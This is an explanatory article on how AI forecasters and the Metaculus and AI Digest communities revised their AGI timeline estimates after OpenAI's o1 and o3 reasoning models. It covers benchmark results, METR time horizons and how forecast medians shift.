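# How AI forecasters revised their AGI dates after OpenAI's o1 and o3

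## What o1 and o3 showed, and how a timeline forecast is stated

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. People ask most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which very roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do, though each forecaster defines it a little differently. Some timelines are one researcher's judgement, while others come from a mathematical model, a survey, or a website that combines many people's guesses.

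OpenAI announced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, in September and December 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward) to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Over the following months, a number of forecasters published new dates for AGI, many of them earlier than their previous ones. However, several forecasters whose predictions are well documented barely changed their dates, and many who shortened their timelines in early 2025 lengthened them by the end of that year and shortened them again in 2026.

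The announcements came amid doubts about whether the usual way of improving language models would keep working. Until then developers had relied mainly on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Bigger models with more data and more computing power had given predictably better results, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (Goldman, 2024) described widespread speculation a month before o3 that this pattern was breaking down. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) recalled the same talk of scaling "hitting a wall".

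OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. It announced o3 in a live stream on 20 December, but at first only safety researchers could apply to use the model. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, recorded the charts shown on screen and OpenAI's plan to launch a smaller o3-mini around the end of January, with the full model shortly afterwards. OpenAI released the full o3 on 16 April 2025. Nearly everyone who revised a forecast in December or January because of o3 therefore relied on published scores, without having used the model.

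### Two ways to improve a reasoning model

OpenAI has not published the exact recipe for o1, but the general method is simple. Developers start with a pretrained language model and give it problems with answers that a program can check, such as competition mathematics questions or coding tasks that come with tests. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, usually many times for each problem. A program marks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the chains of thought that led to correct ones more likely. Over a very large number of problems, the model develops useful habits. OpenAI's o1 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one was failing.

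Developers can then improve the results by doing more reinforcement learning or by letting the finished model reason for longer on each question, a method researchers call inference scaling. OpenAI tested both on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, and found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with each. The charts show computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the axis multiplies computing power by the same factor.

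The scores on the 2024 exam give an idea of what extra computation at answering time can do. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12% of the problems. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. The same model solved 83% when the testers took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers.

This mattered to forecasters because it offered a second way to turn computing power into capability, even if pretraining was slowing down. When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both training computation and thinking time another tenfold and still saw clear gains. How much of the later progress came from thinking time became a separate dispute.

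It was less clear how well the method would work on problems whose answers a program can't check. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, observed that o1 made far fewer mistakes on tasks whose intermediate steps were common in its training data. Forecasters have good reason to shorten their timelines a lot if they expect the gains to spread from mathematics and code to less well-defined work, and much less reason if they don't.

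### The scores that forecasters cited

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing models. Forecasters cited five of o3's results in particular. Willison copied the figures below for GPQA Diamond, Codeforces and ARC-AGI from OpenAI's charts. The earlier scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified come from Binksmith and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What it consists of | Before o3 | o3, December 2024 |
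|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days | 2% (best earlier model) | about 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software issues from GitHub, with automatic tests of each fix | 55% (best at the start of December) | 71.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level | 78.0% (o1) | 87.7% |
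| Codeforces | Programming contests, scored with a rating like those in chess | 1891 (o1) | 2727 |
| ARC-AGI | Visual puzzles: work out a rule from a few examples and apply it | 25–32% (o1) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |

Human scores help in interpreting some of these jumps. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that on the full GPQA set of 448 questions, specialists with or working towards a PhD scored 65%, while skilled non-specialists scored 34% after more than half an hour per question with web access. GPT-4o scored about 51% on the Diamond subset, which keeps only questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. OpenAI recruited PhD holders for comparison, and o1 outscored them, but the company said this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

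On Codeforces, GPT-4o's rating of 808 put it ahead of 11% of human competitors, and o1's first published rating of 1673 put it ahead of 89%. (OpenAI's December chart gave o1 the higher figure in the table, presumably for a later version or a stronger setting.) *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that OpenAI produced the September ratings by simulating contests held after the models' training data ended. The models therefore could not simply have memorised the solutions.

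The other three results need more care. According to Binksmith and colleagues, the SWE-bench figure was the best of five attempts. They refused to count it because a working engineer usually cannot see the hidden tests and choose among five fixes. Other systems also improved from 55% to 62% during December, so the real gap was smaller than the one in the table.

FrontierMath was not fully independent of OpenAI. Epoch AI, which built the test, disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and had access to both problems and solutions, except for a 50-question holdout set that was still in preparation. This access does not prove misuse, but Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reported that the released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

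ARC-AGI had an outside tester from the start. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, who created the benchmark, called o3's result a genuine breakthrough. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet also wrote that o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles. For the high score, o3 produced 1,024 samples for each puzzle, which cost about $4,560 a puzzle at the prices ARC Prize later applied, compared with about $5 to pay a person.

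The o3 that OpenAI released in April was a different model from the December preview, whose scores were behind the first wave of revisions. The preview was costly, and the public never used it. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released version would use less computation per question. ARC Prize reported in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that this version scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium, and below 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The drop from 25% to 10% on FrontierMath may have a similar cause.

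### RE-Bench and the time horizon

Forecasters also relied on two measures from the same months that OpenAI did not announce. Both come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help.

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster or reducing a model's error. It interested forecasters because it resembles the daily work of an AI company, and AI that can do that work might speed up its own development. A score of 1.0 matches a reference solution by an engineer. Binksmith and colleagues put the median human expert's score after eight hours at 0.66, and the 90th-percentile expert's at 1.22. At the end of 2024, the best AI score was 0.61, by a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1-preview scored 0.60. Claude made 128 separate half-hour attempts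 at each problem and kept only the best, so its score is not directly comparable to the median expert's.

The time horizon puts many tasks on one scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and paid skilled professionals to do most of them against the clock. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and a large speed-up of a program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. The researchers then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted this curve:

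p = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and β are numbers fitted for each model. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The number β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

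GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique that reuses METR's data, puts GPT-4's horizon at four minutes. The horizon for o3 was about 110 minutes, above the long-run trend of doubling roughly every seven months. These horizons are measured at 50% reliability, which is low for practical use. At 80% reliability they were four to six times shorter, or roughly 20 to 30 minutes for o3.

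METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do any two-hour job, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most real work. The measured time also depends on who does the task. When METR used problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

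All these scores are now out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a later and harder set of problems (The Next Web, 2026). By May 2026 METR was already warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. This section focuses on how the scores looked to someone making a forecast in early 2025.

### How to read a revision

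A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of picking one date. The usual summary is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Other percentiles show how wide the spread is. For instance, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. This means a one-in-five chance of a result below about 15 hours and the same chance of one above about 40.

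Other people give the mode, the single year they think most likely. For AGI the mode often comes well before the median, because the probability bunches up in the next few years and then trails off over decades. Still others give the probability of AGI by a fixed date. These summaries can react very differently to the same change of mind. Here is an invented forecast, from the end of 2025, and a more cautious revision of it:

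| Year AGI arrives | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 8% |
| 2027 | 17% | 14% |
| 2028 | 12% | 10% |
| 2029 | 8% | 6% |
| 2030 | 6% | 5% |
| 2031 | 3% | 3% |
| 2032 | 3% | 3% |
| 2033 | 3% | 3% |
| Later or never | 38% | 48% |

The cumulative probability passes 50% in 2030 in the first column and in 2033 in the revised column, so the median moved three years later. The probability of AGI by the end of 2028 fell from 39% to 32%, and the mode stayed at 2027. Readers would therefore see no change if the forecaster published only the mode, but a large one if they published only the median.

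The choice of milestone can matter even more. Goldman described AGI as AI that does at least as well as humans "at certain tasks", which chess computers already did in the 1990s. By Chollet's test, from the same week, AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Many forecasters prefer a more specific milestone than AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a coding milestone, which it calls the superhuman coder in its 2025 model and the automated coder in the successor. A more demanding milestone is full automation of AI R&D, when AI can do all the research and engineering of an AI company without people. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One person can consistently expect a superhuman coder in 2028 and TED-AI in 2032, so two people who name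 different years for different milestones may not disagree.

A date can be either the output of a formal model or an all-things-considered forecast, which is a person's final judgement after adjusting for whatever the model leaves out. A new version of a model can shift its output by years while its builders' own views hardly change.

A forecast's median can also move slightly later just because time passes, without any bad news about AI. Suppose 2026 ends without AGI and our invented forecaster learns nothing else. If the 10% assigned to 2026 is spread proportionally over the remaining possibilities, the median of the first forecast moves from 2030 to 2031.

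A forecaster can keep the same date while coming to expect faster progress. Suppose someone's median was the start of 2027 both at the start of 2023 and at the start of 2025. The time remaining halved, from four years to two, so anyone planning a career or a law around the forecast now has half as long. The forecaster has probably also seen some evidence of faster progress in between, since without any the median would have drifted later.

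## The AI Digest survey: forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement

Most evidence on how o3 changed forecasts comes from people who announced that they had changed their minds. People who hadn't changed theirs had less reason to write about it. The AI Digest survey partly avoids this problem because it was already collecting forecasts when OpenAI announced o3.

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened and a month before it closed. AI Digest wanted people to commit to predictions for 2025 that it could check at the end of the year.

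### Questions and respondents

The survey had eleven forecasting questions, all about the end of 2025. Five asked for the best score on a benchmark: RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath, Cybench (40 problems from professional-level cybersecurity competitions) and OSWorld (369 computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts). Four asked for the probability that OpenAI would report a higher level of some risk from its models, for instance in cybersecurity. The last two were about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls.

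Binksmith and colleagues also asked respondents for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project after the year ended, left out the word "cognitive" and took the definition to include robotics. Including robotics would make the milestone harder to reach, but the survey's wording did not require it.

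The survey had 421 respondents after filtering. AI Digest found them mainly through its Twitter account, mailing list and own networks. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Epoch AI notes that these views are fairly common among people who work on AI safety. The respondents are not a representative sample of AI researchers or the public.

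### How the forecasts differed after o3

The final leaderboard covered 413 people, of whom 138 answered before the o3 announcement and 275 afterwards, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Binksmith and colleagues found that the later forecasts were generally more bullish. They plotted the two groups' forecasts for each of the eleven questions, but in the text they discussed the size of the change only for FrontierMath. o3's score of 24% on that benchmark had already beaten the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025.

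Epoch AI gives approximate medians for that question. The earlier group's was "around 30%" below the eventual result of 40.7%, and the later group's was about 10% too high. These must be percentage points, because a median 30% lower in relative terms would be about 28%, a score o3 had not beaten. The median forecast therefore rose from roughly 10% to roughly 50%.

Some of this increase was automatic. The question was about the best score by the end of 2025, and a record can't fall, so anyone answering in January had to start from 24%. The earlier group expected the record to rise 8 points, from 2% to about 10%, while the later group expected it to rise 26 points, from 24% to about 50%. The later group's expected gain was larger in points but smaller in relative terms, a doubling rather than a fivefold increase. Benchmark scores also often follow an S-shaped curve, with slow gains at the bottom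 and faster ones in the middle, so someone whose view of the underlying pace hadn't changed could still expect more points a year from the higher starting level. The FrontierMath medians are therefore only weak evidence that forecasters expected AI to improve faster from then on, though they are good evidence that forecasters took the jump seriously.

The comparison is also between two mostly different groups of people. Someone who took the survey because of the excitement about o3 may well have been more optimistic about AI in November too. Recruitment continued into the survey's last week, when *Predict 2025 AI capabilities (by Sunday)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, encouraged readers to take part and to invite public intellectuals who write about AI. The post included "my most recent forecasts", and AI Digest saved answers as people entered them, so some respondents probably revised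 their numbers while the survey was open. It would have been better to ask the same people the same questions in early December and again in January.

AI Digest also changed the reference scores it showed respondents. After the o3 announcement, it raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%, so even a respondent who had never heard of o3 would have seen much higher starting points. But Epoch AI found that some respondents still reasoned from the 55% figure in their written explanations. The before-and-after comparison is cleaner in this respect for Cybench and OSWorld, because their reference scores stayed the same.

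The new 24% reference score for FrontierMath was AI Digest's estimate of what o3 would score within the survey's limit on computation. OpenAI had reported about 25%, but AI Digest's rules, which Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* reproduces for a matching prediction market, exclude results if the computation costs more than paying a person to do the same task. The new 71.7% reference score for SWE-bench was the best-of-five score that AI Digest did not count, so late respondents who relied on it started almost ten points above the valid record.

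The survey doesn't show whether AGI dates changed after the o3 announcement, because AI Digest combined the responses from before and after it into one distribution of HLMI years, with a median of 2030. About two-thirds of the people on the leaderboard answered after the announcement, so the median mostly reflects opinion at that time. The earlier group might have given the same year or a much later one.

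### What happened by the end of 2025

The table shows each outcome alongside the whole group's median forecast, combining forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement. Where there are two reference scores, AI Digest showed the second after its update.

| Question | Reference score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
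| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right partly by luck, because it combined an earlier group that was about 30 points too low with a later group that was about 10 points too high. A different mix of the two would have given a different median. The later group was still much closer, so o3 improved the forecasts, even if people reacted a little too strongly. One Epoch AI researcher, who wrote in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, admits to the same mistake. Some of the overshoot may also be due to a change of tester, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own evaluation, whereas the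 final result came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was about 18.7%.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, also became less optimistic. The community median for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7% when only 15 people had made a forecast, and a later estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4%. Unlike most of the survey's respondents, they could keep updating their forecasts as results came in, and they ended up close to the outcome.

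The leaderboard gives another hint of how much seeing o3 helped. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finished 41st overall but 8th among those who answered before the announcement. The top 41 therefore included only 8 people from the earlier group, compared with the 14 or so expected based on the group's share of the leaderboard. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who answered a week before the o3 announcement, still came third.

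The group underestimated progress on Cybench more than on any other benchmark. The reference score was too low because AI Digest didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured o1 at 45%. Epoch AI concluded from the respondents' written explanations that some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and that others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ended up solving 32 of the 39 problems the company had set up, according to Cotra's review on Planned Obsolescence.

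Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, were too high. They expected reasoning models to be especially good at its tasks and companies to work hard on a benchmark they liked to advertise. Both arguments were reasonable, and Epoch AI found no clear reason why scores stopped near 81%, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had tested. The AI Futures Project made a similar error in AI 2027, its scenario of rapid AI progress. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, while the best actual score was 74.5%.

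The OSWorld and RE-Bench results are less certain than they look in the table. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so scores from different months are hard to compare. The final score of 72.6% is close to the 72.4% that computer science students scored on the original tasks. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks newer Claude or GPT models might have scored higher if tested, in which case the forecast of 1.1 was too low.

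The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's risk level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the level for model autonomy would do the same. Both happened. Respondents gave only a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but this happened too. Many had doubted that a model could help non-experts enough to meet the threshold. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so that question has no answer.

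Respondents' revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The $4.7 billion starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion, so the outdated baseline explains only a small part of the error. Respondents were also too confident about revenue. Among those who gave an 80% confidence interval, 58% had one that contained the actual figure, compared with 70% to 87% on the other numerical questions.

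### Why good benchmark forecasts don't settle an AGI date

The median respondent expected HLMI in 2030 and was about right on most benchmarks. People with much longer timelines forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the AI Futures Project is right to write only that this result would "naively" suggest the world is on track for HLMI in 2030.

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the first group's mean score was −0.014 and the second's was +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference is tiny, and a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time if the two groups were equally good (*p* = 0.39). People with shorter timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but neither group's forecasts for 2025 were clearly more accurate.

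Two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and still give different AGI dates, because they disagree about how much those scores matter for real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who had a median of around 2031 for AGI, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. One of their central disagreements is how well benchmarks track progress towards AGI, and a correct forecast for SWE-bench doesn't resolve it.

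RE-Bench illustrates the difficulty, even though METR designed it to track the automation of AI research. Its problems give quick, clear feedback and involve little parallel work, while researchers at an AI company deal with millions of lines of code and many experiments at once. An AI system could therefore beat the human reference solutions and still be unable to run a research project. Very low scores in 2025 would have been a reason to doubt a 2030 date, so the benchmark results provide some support for it. They provide about as much support for any later date given by a forecaster who expected similar scores.

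The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but become useful at the slower pace predicted by people with long timelines. Epoch AI largely agrees, though it says revenue may be an exception. Revenue measures usefulness more directly than a benchmark score does, and it grew about 4.8-fold in a year, much faster than this unusually bullish group had expected. That growth is a better reason to shorten a timeline than the accuracy of the group's median FrontierMath forecast. Still, revenue of $30.4 billion is a very small fraction of what employers pay people for cognitive work, and a year of rapid growth from a low base doesn't show how soon AI could do all of that work.

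## Metaculus: how the community's AGI dates moved from 2024 to 2026

Since 2020, the forecasting website Metaculus has run two questions about when AGI will arrive. Members can change their forecasts at any time, so the site, unlike the AI Digest survey, has a continuous record of opinion before and after o3. Journalists and researchers often quote a date from Metaculus as what forecasters expect. In the winter of 2024–25 that date moved earlier, but it is hard to say how much of the change was due to o3.

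### How Metaculus combines forecasts

When a Metaculus question asks for a date, each member assigns probabilities to a range of possible dates. Metaculus publishes a community prediction, which it describes as the median of its members' forecasts weighted by recency. It also publishes the quartiles, the dates by which the combined forecast gives the event a 25% and a 75% chance of having happened.

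Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each member, numbers them from 1 (the oldest) to *N* (the newest), and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*. On a question with 1,500 members, the newest 200 forecasts have about 94% of the total weight, and around 40 new ones are enough to move the community forecast noticeably.

Metaculus members report probabilities directly and build a track record as questions resolve. In a prediction market, people instead buy and sell shares in an outcome, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can try to profit from it. Metaculus forecasts about AGI may not be scored for years, so members have little reason to update old ones.

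### What has to happen for each question to resolve

The easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single AI system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the standard that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences that take common sense to interpret
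- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also has four criteria. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of them. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. It must control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects, with no subject below 75%. It must also solve at least 90% of the programming problems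 in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt.

Both questions also require a unified system that can explain what it is doing, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. A chatbot combined with a separate program for playing Atari games would not qualify.

The date that counts is when someone has built, tested and publicly announced such a system. This could be well after the necessary abilities exist, because companies may not be interested in running these particular tests. Ånestrand (2025) noted in *Forecasting AGI*, a review of prediction markets and Metaculus questions, that most of the best models had no published score on MMLU or APPS.

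### The dates

The tables below combine stored copies of the two questions with figures that other writers quoted at the time. "By" means the copy dates from that day, but the forecast it shows may be older. The middle half is the period between the two quartiles. Both tables end in March 2026, so they don't cover any reaction to models released since.

For weakly general AI:

| When | Median | Middle half | Forecasters | Source |
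|---|---|---|---|---|
| About July 2023 | 2026 | | | The Decoder |
| By 22 December 2024 | 30 May 2027 | | 1,531 | Metaculus |
| By 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | Sept 2025 – Oct 2029 | 1,554 | Metaculus |
| By 30 December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | Sept 2025 – May 2029 | 1,581 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | Dec 2025 – May 2030 | 1,663 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | Jan 2026 – June 2030 | 1,674 | Metaculus |
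| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | | | Metaculus |

Two of the figures for general AI come from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes research and podcasts about AI.

| When | Median | Middle half | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | mid-2057 | | | The Decoder |
| About July 2023 | October 2031 | | | The Decoder |
| By 22 December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027 – April 2043 | 1,437 | Metaculus |
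| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | | | 80,000 Hours |
| February 2025 | about mid-2030 | Dec 2026 – March 2039 | | Ånestrand |
| By 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | Oct 2026 – April 2038 | 1,499 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | Nov 2027 – Dec 2041 | 1,741 | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | | | 80,000 Hours |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | | about 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |

The biggest change came long before reasoning models. Between mid-2022 and mid-2023, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median date for general AI moved about 25 years earlier. It then hardly moved for a year and a half. The median in the December 2024 copy is only three months later than the July 2023 figure, even though o1-preview had been available since September. The median may have drifted later before o1-preview came out, then moved back in response to it.

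### The shift in December 2024

The weak question appears to show how o3 changed the forecast. A copy from 22 December 2024, two days after the o3 announcement, gives 30 May 2027. The copy from 30 December gives 14 October 2026, seven and a half months earlier.

The May 2027 date in the copy from 22 December must be older than the copy itself. That copy shows 1,531 forecasters, but one from the day before already shows 1,554, with a median of 11 December 2026, and the number of forecasters normally only goes up. Copies can be weeks out of date. One from 28 January 2025 still shows the figures from when there were 1,554 forecasters, although the total had reached 1,581 by 30 December.

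About five and a half months of the seven-and-a-half-month shift had already happened by 21 December. For o3 to have caused that part, at least 23 new people would have had to join within about a day of the announcement. This isn't impossible, but most of the change much more likely came before the announcement. The remaining two months or so could plausibly be due to o3, though some of that shift may also predate it.

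### The larger shift in early 2025

The median for general AI moved much further, from January 2032 to April 2030. According to 80,000 Hours' figure, only about six months of that shift had occurred by the start of 2025, and the other fifteen months came in the next seven weeks or so.

People may have taken time to absorb the o3 results, but there was plenty of other news in those weeks. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, and OpenAI released o3-mini. 80,000 Hours also recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January that the company was now confident it knew how to build AGI. The timing fits a response to reasoning models in general better than one to the o3 announcement alone.

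80,000 Hours measured the later reversal as a shift from July 2031 to November 2033, a little over two years. Measured from the low point in February 2025, it was three years and seven months. By August 2025 the median was July 2032, six months later than in the December 2024 copy, so the shortening had already been fully reversed. The date for the weak question had also moved back to May 2027 by July. The Metaculus dates were already moving later around the middle of 2025, although the pessimism about AI progress is usually associated with the second half of the year.

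### How much of the reversal was just time passing

Part of this reversal would have happened without any bad news, because a median moves later when time passes without AGI, as the first section explained. The effect is especially strong for the weak question, because its forecasters gave a high probability to the very near future. At the end of December 2024, their combined forecast was a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 1 September 2025.

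Suppose all the forecasters had kept that view until July, ruled out the months that had passed, and raised the probabilities of the remaining dates in proportion. Their median would have moved from October 2026 to the second half of 2027, by a rough interpolation between the published quartiles. The actual median was 2 May 2027. The forecasters therefore didn't need to become more pessimistic for the date to move by more than six months. The date given in March 2026, April 2028, is also no later than the August 2025 forecast would imply after another half a year without success.

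Time passing explains less of the change for general AI. The same rough calculation, applied to the February 2025 forecast, gives a median somewhere in 2032 by January 2026, but the actual median was November 2033. Perhaps half of the lengthening came from time passing, and the other one and a half to two years came from forecasters changing their views or from a change in who was forecasting.

The later versions of 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* show a similar pattern. In February 2026, the organisation reported a 25% chance of general AI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier. The passage of a year would by itself have pushed both dates back somewhat.

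By March 2026 the Metaculus community's date for general AI had moved earlier again, from November 2033 to September 2032. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a forecasting company's comparison of published forecasts, found that every forecaster it tracked who updated their AGI dates between January and April 2026 also moved them earlier.

### New members and old forecasts

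The median can also move without anyone changing their mind. Between the copies from December 2024 and February 2025, 62 people joined the question on general AI, a small share of its 1,499 forecasters. But the formula weights recent forecasts so heavily that, if no existing forecaster had updated, these 62 people would have had about 56% of the total weight.

Many existing members surely updated their forecasts, so the true share was smaller. Still, the fall to April 2030 may partly reflect the same selection effect as in the AI Digest survey, with o3 attracting people who already expected AGI soon.

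Another 242 people joined by August 2025. By the same calculation, they could have had up to 95% of the weight. The February and August medians may therefore come from two largely different groups, and the data don't show whether people in both groups moved their dates earlier or later.

Old forecasts matter less than one might expect from the total number of members, because the formula gives most of them almost no weight. But it ranks forecasts by order, not age, so if few people update for several months, a forecast from before o3 can still be among the most recent and count heavily. Old forecasts also keep some probability on dates that have already passed, which makes the combined median earlier than it would be if everyone updated. This effect counteracts the automatic lengthening described above, so the weak question's slightly earlier dates aren't good evidence of growing optimism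 either.

Forecasts can differ by nearly two decades depending on the group. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2022, 33 superforecasters with excellent records on political questions gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the same definition. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting team that had engaged more deeply with AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so they aren't directly comparable. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus members are also unusually interested in AI.

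### Criteria that reasoning models barely affect

The question on general AI resolves only when one system meets all four criteria, so its date depends on whichever criterion is met last. For example, a member might expect AI to meet the coding criterion in 2029 and the robotics criterion in 2032. If this person moves the coding date up to 2026 after seeing o3, their forecast for general AI stays at 2032.

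In February 2025, Ånestrand considered robotics and APPS the two criteria furthest from being met, and thought robotics would probably be the limiting factor. GPT-4o had already scored 88.7% on MMLU without reasoning training, so o3 had little room to improve on that score. GPT-4 had scored only 22% on APPS, and Ånestrand guessed from o3's SWE-bench result that o3 would exceed 50%. o3 was therefore strong evidence about coding but weak evidence about the robotics criterion, which involved building a model car.

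Yet the date for general AI moved by 21 months. Some members may have expected better AI to speed up robotics research. It seems at least as likely that many read the question as being about AGI in the ordinary sense and didn't consider each criterion. If so, the median is a better measure of general opinion about AI than the question's definition suggests, but a worse forecast of when the question will resolve.

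80,000 Hours also criticises the definition as too easy in other respects. None of the criteria tests whether a system can pursue a long project or come up with new scientific ideas. An AI could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

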